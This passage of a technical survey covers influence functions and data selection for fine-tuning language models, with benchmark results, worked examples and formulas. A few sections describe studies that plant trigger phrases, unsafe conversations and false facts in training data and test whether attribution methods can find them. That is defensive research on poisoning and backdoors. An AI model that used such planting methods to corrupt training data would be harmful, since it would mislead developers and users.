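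### Reusing old gradients

An example's influence changes as the model learns, so a developer may want to select data again later in training. In the ClusterUCB tests, a method that selected new data at the start of every epoch averaged 38.0, compared with 36.3 for LESS. Each new selection normally requires computing new gradients for the whole pool.

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing LESS, Selecting Better*, measured how quickly candidate gradients go out of date. They scored examples using candidate gradients from step 80 of a training run and target gradients from step 120, which are quick to compute because the query set is small, and compared the scores with a full recalculation at step 120. Across seven settings, with two models, two pools and two target tasks, the rank correlation was between 0.952 and 0.991. But the scores from the old gradients missed 10% to 22% of the examples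 that the full recalculation placed in the top tenth. When GPT-2 scored data for LLaMA 2, the correlation over the whole pool was also high, but the top examples were not all the same.

Su and colleagues address this by ranking the pool with the old gradients and recomputing gradients for only the top 30%. An example in the new top tenth is very unlikely to have ranked below the top 30% before. The method recovered the exact top tenth in all seven settings and cut the time spent on candidate gradients by a factor of 3.5 to 3.6. Recomputing a random 30% of the pool recovered only 89% to 92% of the top tenth. The first selection still needs gradients for the whole pool, so the savings begin with the second. Over four checkpoints, the method needs an average of $1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$ gradients per example instead of 4.

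The recomputed examples also show when the old gradients are no longer reliable. Each has an old and a new score, and a low correlation between the two means that the ranking has changed too much. This correlation was below 0.65 in the four cases where the method recovered less than 95% of the correct examples. Gradients from very early in training went out of date fastest.

Finding the exact set of top-scoring examples helps only if they make a good training set. In one experiment, the pool was half GSM8K problems and half examples from Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and the target was GSM8K. The 1,000 highest-scoring examples were all GSM8K problems with prompts of similar length. Qwen3 4B Base solved 26.3% of the test problems after training on them and 38.9% after training on 1,000 random examples. Selecting examples by the same scores, but with quotas for source and prompt length,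 raised the result to 55.3%.

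## Testing whether influence estimates are right

When the highest-scoring examples train a worse model than random ones, as in Su and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, the scores may have been wrong about the individual examples. It may also be that each score was right but the examples were too alike to make a good training set. Comparing influence estimates with the results of actual training runs can distinguish between these explanations.

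### What the estimates assume

Five assumptions lie behind the estimates, and each would fail in a recognisable way:

- Training steps are small enough for the loss to change almost linearly. If they are not, predictions will match measurements over a few steps and drift away from them over a longer run.
- The effects of individual examples add up. If they do not, predictions for groups will be wrong even where predictions for single examples are right.
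- The model is near convergence, which only the classical formula requires. If it is not, further training will change the model even on exactly the same data, and scores will differ between checkpoints.
- Compressed gradients keep the differences that matter. If they do not, the ranking will change when someone recomputes it with full gradients.
- A lower loss on the query examples means better behaviour. If it does not, the loss will fall as predicted but test results will not improve.

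### Retraining with and without the examples

The reference test is to train one model with certain examples and another without them, then compare their losses on the target. For a single example, the effect is usually too small to detect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out that training twice on the same data generally gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the batches are random. The estimates from influence functions and TracIn are also inconsistent when only the order of the data changes, according to *f-INE* (2025).

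Suppose the target loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing one example raises it by 0.0001. Measuring that rise with a standard error of half its size would take 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without. Removing 1,000 such examples together would raise the loss by 0.1 if their effects add up, and a single pair of runs would probably be enough to detect the increase.

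To test influence estimates, researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, predict the effect of leaving each one out by adding up its examples' influence scores, and retrain without it to measure the real effect. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes in loss. It tests only the order of the effects, so estimates that are all ten times too large can still get a perfect score of 1.

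Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, used 400 retrained copies of a fine-tuned GPT-2 to compare four methods on 50 target texts.

| Method | How it estimates influence | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses the classical formula with an approximate Hessian | 0.26 |
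| TrackStar | Uses a cruder Hessian and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC's near-perfect score applies to one particular training run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on small GPT-2-style models learning arithmetic from scratch. Over stretches of 100 training steps, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. Over a full run of about 30,500 steps, with a smaller model, it was 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another. Changing the seed, the batch size or the optimiser gave a ranking of the same blocks of text that correlated with the original at 0.09 at most. The dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint, which is much closer to the scores used for data selection, had an LDS near zero even over short stretches.

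Patterns across kinds of data carried over between runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were always over-represented among the most helpful blocks, though also among the most harmful ones. This matters for LESS, which scores examples in one run and trains on them in another. Fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained model each time, so its rankings may be more stable than those from training from scratch. Still, such scores seem safer to trust for types of examples than for individual ones. This difference would also help explain how one model can select useful data for another.

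A developer who cannot do hundreds of training runs can test influence estimates with two, one without the data rated most influential and one without a random sample of the same size. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text about biosecurity, then retrained it without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC rated most influential. The loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

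### Checking whether top-scoring examples resemble the target

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and tested three estimates: the plain dot product of gradients, and LiSSA and DataInf, which both approximate the classical formula. They compared these with representation similarity, the cosine similarity between the model's embeddings of two texts.

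In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful answer was itself harmful. In the others, the top-ranked example had to belong to the same class as the test item or contain the same trigger phrase, which had been planted to make the model misbehave. The table shows how often the top-ranked example met these criteria with Llama 2 7B.

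| What the top example had to match | Influence estimates | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, 50% of data harmful | 93–95% | 98% |
| Harmfulness, 8% of data harmful | 0–7% | 98% |
| Emotion, 5 classes | 27–33% | 89% |
| Grammatical change, 10 classes | 14–39% | 100% |
| Type of arithmetic problem, 10 classes | 98–99% | 100% |
| Trigger phrase, one in use | 72–73% | 100% |
| Trigger phrase, five in use | 26–43% | 100% |

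When 8% of the data was harmful, random picks would have been right 8% of the time, but two of the estimates were right less than 1% of the time. Those two must have systematically ranked harmless examples at the top. Outliers with very large gradients are a plausible cause, since all three estimates use dot products instead of cosine similarity.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations, one of which concerns damping, a small constant $\lambda$ added to the Hessian's diagonal so that it has a stable inverse. They argue that a language model's Hessian has few directions with any curvature, so the damped inverse is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and corrects almost nothing. The small number of curved directions is not enough to establish this, because the gradients may lie mostly along them. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a flat direction gets a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$, while a direction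 with a curvature of 10 gets $1/10.1 \approx 0.1$, about a hundred times less.

The second explanation is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the estimates' accuracy fluctuated during training. The third is that changes in parameters do not correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of 0.13, but harmless fine-tuning barely changed how often the model complied with harmful requests, while harmful fine-tuning raised the rate by 91 percentage points. However, influence scores depend on the direction of the parameter change as well as its size, so the equal distances are not evidence against them.

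The study also assumes that the most influential example has the same label as the target. Its most useful result for data selection does not depend on that assumption. On the emotion and grammar tasks, models trained on examples chosen by influence did worse than models trained on examples chosen by representation similarity, and on the arithmetic task they did about equally well.

### DATE-LM: selection, filtering and tracing facts

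In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared influence methods with simpler ones on three uses. For one of these, data selection, they chose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples for each target test and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them. The simpler methods included BM25, which ranks examples by the words they share with the query set, and RDS+, a form of representation similarity that averages over all the tokens in a text, weighted by position.

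| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mean of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11 |

LESS did slightly worse than random selection on all three tests. Jiao and colleagues ran it with a single checkpoint to save compute, a change that had nearly halved its lead over random selection in the original tests.

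A related test on pretraining data suggests that better estimates might not have helped much. In that test, Jiao and colleagues also tried training on each example for one step and measuring the actual change in target loss. Models trained on the examples this method selected averaged 50.4 on seven tests, compared with 50.3 for gradient cosine and 49.8 for random selection. Gradient cosine was therefore nearly as good as measuring one-step effects exactly. A classifier that picks educational text and ignores the target scored 50.6. The larger problem was that one-step effects on the chosen target were an imperfect guide to the final results.

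The other two uses start from a known cause. In one, Jiao and colleagues hid 97 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. In the other, they planted false facts, such as an Italian cheese coming from Canada. They measured how well each method found the planted examples, then removed the examples it ranked highest and retrained the model. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. A detection score of 1 means that every unsafe conversation ranked above every harmless one. WildGuard is a language model trained to recognise unsafe content.

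| Method | Detection of unsafe examples | Unsafe answers after removal | Share of false examples in top 50 | False answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | – | 31% | 27% |
| WildGuard | 0.56 | 27% | – | – |
| Representation similarity | 0.99 | 29% | 63% | 20% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.28 | – | 63% | 1% |
| LESS | 0.50 | 23% | 49% | 23% |

A method could detect the planted examples well without choosing the examples whose removal changed the model most. Representation similarity detected unsafe examples almost perfectly, but removing the top 30 examples chosen by LESS gave the lowest rate of unsafe answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Gradient cosine and representation similarity found equal shares of the false examples, yet removing gradient cosine's top choices nearly eliminated the false answers.

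These retraining results should be read with some caution because neither test has a control with random examples removed. The false-fact test also used only questions that the original model always answered falsely, so almost any retraining would lower the rate of false answers. A model trained with no unsafe examples gave unsafe answers 32% of the time, more than any filtered model in the table, which suggests considerable variation between runs.

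The influence methods also did much worse when Jiao and colleagues added examples of a model refusing unsafe requests. For the 8-billion-parameter model, LESS's average detection score fell from 0.63 to 0.37 and representation similarity's fell from 0.99 to 0.59, while WildGuard's hardly changed. LESS and representation similarity apparently responded more to the topic and style of the requests than to whether the answers were safe.

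### Controlled splits in pretraining

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on a corpus with and without all the sentences that had a given property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun like "himself". This was to establish which sentences taught a model something. They kept only the test items that the model trained on the full corpus got right and the other model got wrong, such as choosing "The boy hurt himself" over "The boy hurt herself". They then ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version of each item minus their influence on the incorrect one.

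With the largest grammar model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the best method's top ten contained the target property 86% of the time for phrases like "There are few cars". This figure was at most 51% for certain questions and for words such as "anymore", and 30% for reflexives. BM25 found reflexives every time, presumably because the two versions differ only in the pronoun.

Most of the other top-ranked sentences were relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment on 15 grammatical patterns in which removing influential sentences without the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences. So at least some of the apparent misses do influence the model.

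For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both the subject and the answer. This count is stricter than the retraining test, which for less common names also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two. So some of the sentences counted as misses were among those whose removal made the model lose the fact. Other misses were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. They used one random seed throughout and did not retrain without the top-ranked sentences.

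### How far the studies conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Li and colleagues mostly checked whether the top example has the expected label, and representation similarity is very good at finding examples that do. The removal tests in DATE-LM measured whether a group of examples changes the model, and gradient methods usually did better on them. Neither test shows that the top-scoring examples make a good training set. A few planted examples may be the only source of a false fact, so removing them has a large effect, whereas thousands of maths problems may all teach the same skill, so removing a few may have little effect. In pretraining, a model can also learn a pattern from many indirect sources, so a single correct answer is harder to define.

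Defenders reply that retraining is the wrong standard. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence functions and retraining into five parts. The largest came from comparing a model retrained from scratch with one adjusted from its current state, from damping, and from stopping before convergence. Errors in the linear approximation and in the inverse Hessian were at least ten times smaller for most networks. They found that influence functions closely match the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

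$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(h_\theta(x_i), h_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(\theta; z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the current parameters, $h$ is the model's output, and $D$ measures how far an output has moved. The solution is a model that does worse on example $z$ while otherwise changing as little as possible. This is a sensible way to find mislabelled examples in an existing model's training data. It is less relevant to selection, where the aim is to predict the result of a new training run, although fine-tuning does start from a fixed pretrained model.

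The other reply is that better Hessian approximations would help. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) tested this on tiny handwritten-digit classifiers, with about 5,000 retrainings per setting. More accurate approximations generally gave influence estimates that agreed better with retraining, though the advantage shrank as training neared convergence. In language models, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, beat gradient cosine on all four grammar tests and on facts.

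When DATE-LM tested methods for detecting unsafe examples with Llama 3.2 1B, switching from the dot product of gradients to their cosine similarity helped more than correcting for curvature with EK-FAC. The average score was 0.55 for the plain dot product, 0.61 for EK-FAC and 0.69 for cosine similarity. EK-FAC also took 12 hours, against 1.25 for cosine similarity, and needed too much memory and compute to run on the 8-billion-parameter model.

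## Matching a target task and assembling the final set

Selecting the top-scoring examples can produce a redundant set even when the scores are accurate. Near-duplicates have nearly equal scores, so if one of them ranks at the top, the others do too. They are common in scraped text. *TSDS* (Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas, 2024) cites a study of web crawls in which 14% to 52% of documents were near-duplicates. One subtask can also fill most of the set just because its scores are higher than the others'. According to *Rethinking Data Selection*, examples selected by difficulty are also often redundant and cover only a small part of the data.

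To avoid these problems, a selector needs a good measure of how similar each candidate is to each query example, and a sensible rule for using those similarities to choose the set.

### Similarity by embedding

The gradient features in LESS are one such measure. Embeddings take less compute because they need only a forward pass. Some selectors get them from a sentence encoder, a small model trained to produce embeddings. Others use a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

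RDS+, a method from Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, averages the hidden states $h_i$ of the model's last layer over all $L$ tokens of an example:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} j}.$$

RDS+ averages the hidden states of each text's tokens, giving later tokens more weight. In a three-token text, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. This makes sense because a language model computes each hidden state from the current token and the ones before it, so later states reflect more of the text. RDS+ then takes the cosine similarity between each candidate's average and each query example's average. It had the best average score of the methods that Ivison and colleagues tested, on pools of up to 5.8 million examples.

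In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that such embeddings are highly redundant. They replaced every number in the candidates' embeddings with its sign, +1 or −1, and selected 50,000 examples for GSM8K. Ling-mini-2.0, a 16-billion-parameter model, scored 87.7% after training on these examples, compared with 87.6% after training on examples selected using the original embeddings.

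Redundancy does harm if a large component common to all the text embeddings hides the differences between them. For example, the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Whitening subtracts the pool's mean embedding, then rotates and rescales the embeddings so that all directions are uncorrelated and vary equally. Shu and colleagues' CRDS-W whitens the embeddings and keeps 512 or 1,024 of their 4,096 dimensions. Their CRDS-R applies random projection to each of the encoder's last 18 layers and joins the results.

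The data selected for Ling-mini-2.0 came from a pool of 2 million examples. The scores are averages over four benchmarks. The last two rows of CRDS-W results are recalculated from the paper's figures for each size.

| Selection method | 70,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| RDS+ | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| CRDS-R | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| CRDS-W, better size on each benchmark | 84.0 | 83.9 |
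| CRDS-W, always 512 dimensions | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| CRDS-W, always 1,024 dimensions | 83.0 | 83.2 |

Training on the full pool scored 83.3. The paper's main result, that CRDS-W beats the full pool with 3.5% of the data, depends on choosing the better of two sizes separately for each benchmark. With either size fixed, CRDS-W at best equals the full pool. The ranking of methods also changed with the model and pool. When Shu and colleagues selected 40,000 examples from another pool for Qwen2.5 7B, random selection scored 67.6, CRDS-R 69.7, and choosing the longest responses 73.6. On Ling-mini-2.0, choosing the longest responses had scored eight points below random selection.

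### Rules for picking from the table

Suppose a selector can keep three of six candidates, and their similarities to three query examples are as follows:

| Candidate | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The best-match rule scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any query. It picks A, B and C, all of which match query 1. LESS uses a version of this rule that first averages the queries within each subtask.

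Greedy round-robin takes the queries in turn and picks the most similar remaining candidate for each. It picks A for query 1, D for query 2 and F for query 3, so A is the only candidate both rules pick. To select for several tasks at once, Ivison and colleagues score each candidate by its best match within each task and then pick candidates for each task in turn.

Round-robin gives every query an equal share of the budget, even an odd query that nothing in the pool resembles. It also does not compare the chosen examples with one another, so with room for a fourth example, it would pick B even if B is almost a copy of A. A similarity threshold like DEITA's, which Han and Huang also use, would skip B in that case.

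Other rules come from optimal transport, the problem of moving a quantity from one set of points to another as cheaply as possible, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance. TSDS starts with a probability of $1/M$ on each of the $M$ queries and moves it to the candidates by solving

$$\min_{\gamma}\ \frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,d_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\,G(\gamma).$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount moved from query $i$ to candidate $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $C$ is a scaling constant. $G$ penalises departures from an even spread over the whole pool, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between closeness and diversity.

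For one choice of $G$, the solution splits each query's probability equally among its $K$ nearest candidates, where $\alpha$ determines $K$. Nayak and colleagues call this rule KNN-Uniform. With $K = 2$ in the table above, query 1 gives 1/6 each to A and B, query 2 gives 1/6 each to D and E, and query 3 gives 1/6 each to F and E. E receives 1/3 in total, more than any other candidate, although neither of the simpler rules selected it.

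Duplicates still distort the result, because 100 copies of a text together receive 100 times the probability of a single example. A second version, KNN-KDE, estimates how many candidates are close to each one and divides its weight by that number. If A and B are near-copies, each counts as half an example. Assuming the neighbourhood adds up to two full examples, Query 1 then gives 1/12 to A, 1/12 to B and 1/6 to C.

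Liu and colleagues draw the training set at random from these probabilities, whereas Nayak and colleagues take the candidates with the highest probabilities. If a text appears 100 times, random draws pick a copy of it about as often as they pick a unique example, but a ranking may put all 100 copies below the cut-off.

Nayak and colleagues also propose a rule based on unbalanced optimal transport (UOT). Ordinary optimal transport fixes how much probability each candidate must receive, which forces some onto irrelevant examples. UOT replaces that requirement with a weak penalty, so the solution can ignore those examples.

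Submodular selection scores a set with diminishing returns, so the value an example adds never rises as the set grows. One submodular measure, facility location, sums each query's highest similarity to any chosen example. In the table, C comes first with a value of 1.35. A would be worth 1.30 on its own but adds only 0.05 after C, so the next picks are F, which adds 0.40, and then D, which adds 0.25. After that, no candidate adds more than 0.05.

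### Varying the measure and the rule separately

Earlier papers changed several things at once. LESS used the best-match rule to select 13,533 examples from one pool, while RDS+ used round-robin to select 10,000 from another. Nayak and colleagues varied the similarity measure and the picking rule separately. They mainly fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data from the Tulu 2 pool, for five target tasks: BBH, GSM8K, TyDiQA, MMLU-Pro and a set of coding problems called Codex. The query sets had 8 to 81 examples.

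To test whether data closer to the queries is better, they ranked the whole pool by round-robin, split the ranking into ten bands and trained a model on the first 500 examples of each. With LESS features, the nearest band gave the lowest loss on the query examples for every task, and the loss rose consistently with distance. With RDS+ or a sentence encoder, the relation between distance and loss was weak, and the farthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss, as with RDS+ on BBH. The comparison somewhat favours LESS, because its features are designed to predict the loss on those same query examples.

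Lower loss did not always bring better test scores. With LESS features, training on nearer bands tended to give higher scores on four of the five tasks. The sentence encoder's nearest band beat LESS's nearest band on four of the five, despite a much higher query loss. When Nayak and colleagues split the nearest band into ten smaller ones, LESS features still predicted the order of their losses, but the test scores were similar. Many sets of nearby examples may therefore be about equally good.

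They then trained on 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples. They first compared measures while keeping the round-robin rule fixed, then compared rules while keeping the LESS features fixed. They repeated the experiments on 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer pool with broader coverage of maths, coding and other skills.

| | Tulu 2 pool, Llama 2 7B | Dolci Instruct pool, five models |
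|---|---|---|
| Best measure by test score | LESS on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro; RDS+ on GSM8K | RDS+ and the sentence encoder often equal or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K; LESS leads on TyDiQA |
| Best rule at small budgets | Round-robin | No consistent winner |
| Best rule at large budgets | UOT and KNN-KDE | No consistent winner |
| Random selection | Often behind at small budgets, competitive at larger ones | Competitive at larger budgets |

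On the Tulu 2 pool, the best-match rule did worse than the other rules on three of the five tasks. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the rule picks examples close to only some of the queries, as in the invented table. Their results with four newer models on that pool were broadly similar, although no measure was best in every case. In a test with Llama 3.2 3B, selecting for all five tasks together gave much the same results as selecting for each separately.

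As in the original LESS experiments, some much smaller models could score the data. Data selected with either of two 135-million-parameter SmolLM models matched or beat random data on every task, and sometimes beat data selected with Llama 2 7B itself. Data selected with Pythia 160M, a model of about the same size, often did no better than random data.

### The bounds on test loss

Nayak and colleagues show that all these rules roughly minimise a distance between the selected set $\mathcal{S}$ and the query set $\mathcal{Q}$. They then prove a bound on the loss on the test set $\mathcal{T}$, which holds with high probability:

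$$L_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_{\mathcal{S}}) \le W(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{Q}) + W(\mathcal{Q},\mathcal{T}) + L_{\mathcal{S}}(\theta_{\mathcal{S}}) + \epsilon + \tilde{\lambda}.$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest transport cost between two sets. $L_{\mathcal{S}}(\theta_{\mathcal{S}})$ is the loss on the training set, and $\epsilon$ accounts for the error from using small samples. The last term, $\tilde{\lambda}$, is small only if a model trained on some subset of the pool does well on the selected, query and test examples at once.

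Moving the selected set closer to the query set reduces the first term. It cannot make up for a query set that represents the test poorly, which increases the second term, or for a pool that lacks the necessary skills, which makes $\tilde{\lambda}$ large. Noisy or contradictory answers can raise the training loss even if the examples are close to the queries.

The bound is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. It assumes a loss based on the absolute difference between a prediction and a target, not the loss used to train language models. The number of query examples it requires also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. LESS features have 8,192 dimensions, but the query set for GSM8K has only 8 examples.

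A second theorem bounds how much the closest possible subset can improve on a random one. The bound's leading term shrinks with the budget as $B^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This agrees with the finding that random selection catches up at larger budgets, but with $d = 8{,}192$, the term shrinks by only 0.04% when the budget grows from 500 to 10,000 examples. Nayak and colleagues note that the features may vary in far fewer directions, which would make the predicted decline faster.

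### Balancing several skills

Selecting data by comparing scores across tasks requires the scores to be on the same scale. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, found that the scale of influence scores differs between tasks. They used LESS to select from UltraInteract, a pool of about 288,000 reasoning examples, with seven target benchmarks and an equal number of query examples for each. MMLU had by far the highest average influence, although it has little in common with the pool. LESS therefore selected the most examples for MMLU, but with a 10% budget, the resulting model scored 64.7 on it, compared with 64.9 for random selection.

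Answer length may be part of the cause. In six of the seven benchmarks, shorter answers went with higher average influence, and MMLU's answers are the shortest. Cosine similarity apparently does not remove all of the bias towards short answers.

Dai and colleagues' method, BIDS, first puts the scores on one scale. For each query example, it subtracts the mean influence over all candidates and divides by the standard deviation. It then builds the set one example at a time, choosing the candidate $i$ with the highest value of

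$$\Delta_i = \max_j\,(a_{ij} - \bar{a}_j),$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the candidate's normalised influence on query $j$ and $\bar{a}_j$ is the average for the examples already chosen.

Suppose one candidate's influence on an MMLU question is 0.004, where the mean is 0.003 and the standard deviation is 0.001. Another's influence on a coding question is 0.0009, where the mean is 0.0003 and the standard deviation is 0.0002. The first candidate has the higher raw score, but the second has the higher normalised score, 3 compared with 1. If the examples already chosen have average normalised scores of 0 on the MMLU question and 2.5 on the coding question, subtracting those averages leaves 1 for the first candidate and 0.5 for the second, so the first ranks higher.

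The table gives average scores on the seven benchmarks for Llama 3 8B. Training on the full pool for one epoch gave 46.9.

| Selection method | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| LESS | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| Highest influence on any query, raw scores | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Highest influence on any query, normalised scores | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 |

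Normalisation and one-at-a-time selection both helped, but the gains were very uneven across skills. At the 10% budget, IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, accounted for about two thirds of BIDS's lead over random selection. At 15%, BIDS averaged slightly below random selection on the other six benchmarks.

The harm from an unbalanced set was clearer on the pool from the original LESS experiments. With a 10% budget, Llama 3 8B scored 24.3 on BBH with data selected by LESS, 40.0 with random data and 53.5 with data selected by BIDS. Models trained on LESS's selection tended to write "Let's think step by step" and then stop. The balancing steps also work with embeddings. At the 10% budget on UltraInteract, they raised the score of an older form of RDS, which uses only the last token's hidden state, from 44.6 to 45.5.

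### Penalising overlap at very small budgets

BIDS balances the queries but never measures how similar the chosen examples are to one another. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, do this with a graph-cut objective. Their method, QSGS, repeatedly adds the candidate $x$ with the highest value of

$$\text{Rel}(x) - 2\lambda \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{S}} w(x, x').$$

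$\text{Rel}(x)$ is the candidate's total influence on all the query examples, $w$ is the similarity between two candidates' gradients, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the invented table, let each candidate's relevance be the sum of its row. Suppose A, B and C have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, every other pair has a similarity of 0.2, and $\lambda = 0.25$. C comes first, with 1.35. A's value then falls from 1.30 to 0.85, while D's falls only from 1.20 to 1.10, so D comes second. E comes third, with 0.80 against 0.75 for A. The set avoids near-copies but leaves out F, the best match for query 3, so penalising overlap does not guarantee that every query gets a good match.

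The objective is submodular, but adding a redundant example can lower its value. Some randomised algorithms guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible value for such objectives. Zhao and colleagues use the simpler greedy procedure and acknowledge that it lacks this guarantee.

They tested QSGS on a pool of about 270,000 examples, with three models and three benchmarks. The table shows MMLU scores for Llama 2 7B.

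| Selection method | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 45.9 | 45.0 |
| LESS | 50.2 | 46.3 | 45.2 |
| QSGS | 51.1 | 48.5 | 47.9 |

QSGS's lead over LESS grew from 0.9 to 2.7 points as the budget shrank, which would be expected if near-copies waste a larger share of a small set. With a 0.5% budget, or about 1,350 examples, QSGS beat LESS in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 points on average. Word matching with BM25 was a stronger competitor for Llama 2 7B. It scored 46.6 on MMLU and 39.8 on BBH, compared with 40.1 for QSGS on BBH.

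QSGS also adds at most ten synthetic examples. The model writes new examples based on the query set, and QSGS keeps those whose gradients best match the part of the target gradient that the selected data doesn't cover. In an ablation on MMLU, replacing top-score selection with the graph cut raised the score from 45.9 to 47.4, and adding the synthetic examples raised it to 47.9. Facility location did worse than taking the top scores. Because there were so few query examples, it had found a good match for each after about ten picks, and its remaining choices were close to random.

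On Mistral 7B, QSGS with 0.5% of the data came within 0.2 points of training on the full pool on all three benchmarks. But full-pool training is a weak baseline for this model, because in the original LESS experiments Mistral 7B scored about two points higher on MMLU and BBH without any fine-tuning than after training on the full pool.

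## Choosing among preference pairs that are already labelled

An SFT example is worth training on if its answer is good. A preference pair trains the model on the difference between two answers, so its value depends more on how they differ than on how good either one is. The model learns nothing useful from the label on two excellent answers that differ only in wording, but it can learn from two poor answers that differ in one important respect, such as whether a sum is right. Even a large difference teaches little if the model already ranks the two answers correctly.

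### How strongly each pair affects training

The DPO loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$ is the implicit margin, the reward margin according to the model in training. The derivative of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Because the reference model is frozen, $m$ changes only through $\beta \log \pi$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

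A training step therefore makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight.

| Implicit margin | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Suppose a model correctly ranks the cautious answer about the late train higher, by a margin of 2. With the correct label, the pair has a weight of 0.12. If an annotator swaps the labels, the margin becomes −2, the weight rises to 0.88, and training pushes the model towards the worse answer. A correctly labelled pair that the model ranks wrongly by the same margin also has a weight of 0.88, so DPO's weights do not distinguish mislabelled pairs from hard ones.

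At the start of DPO the model is identical to its reference, so every implicit margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5. A selector that uses implicit margins therefore needs a model that has already had some preference training. The alternative is an external margin, the difference between the scores that a separate reward model or judge gives the two answers.

### Small margins or large ones

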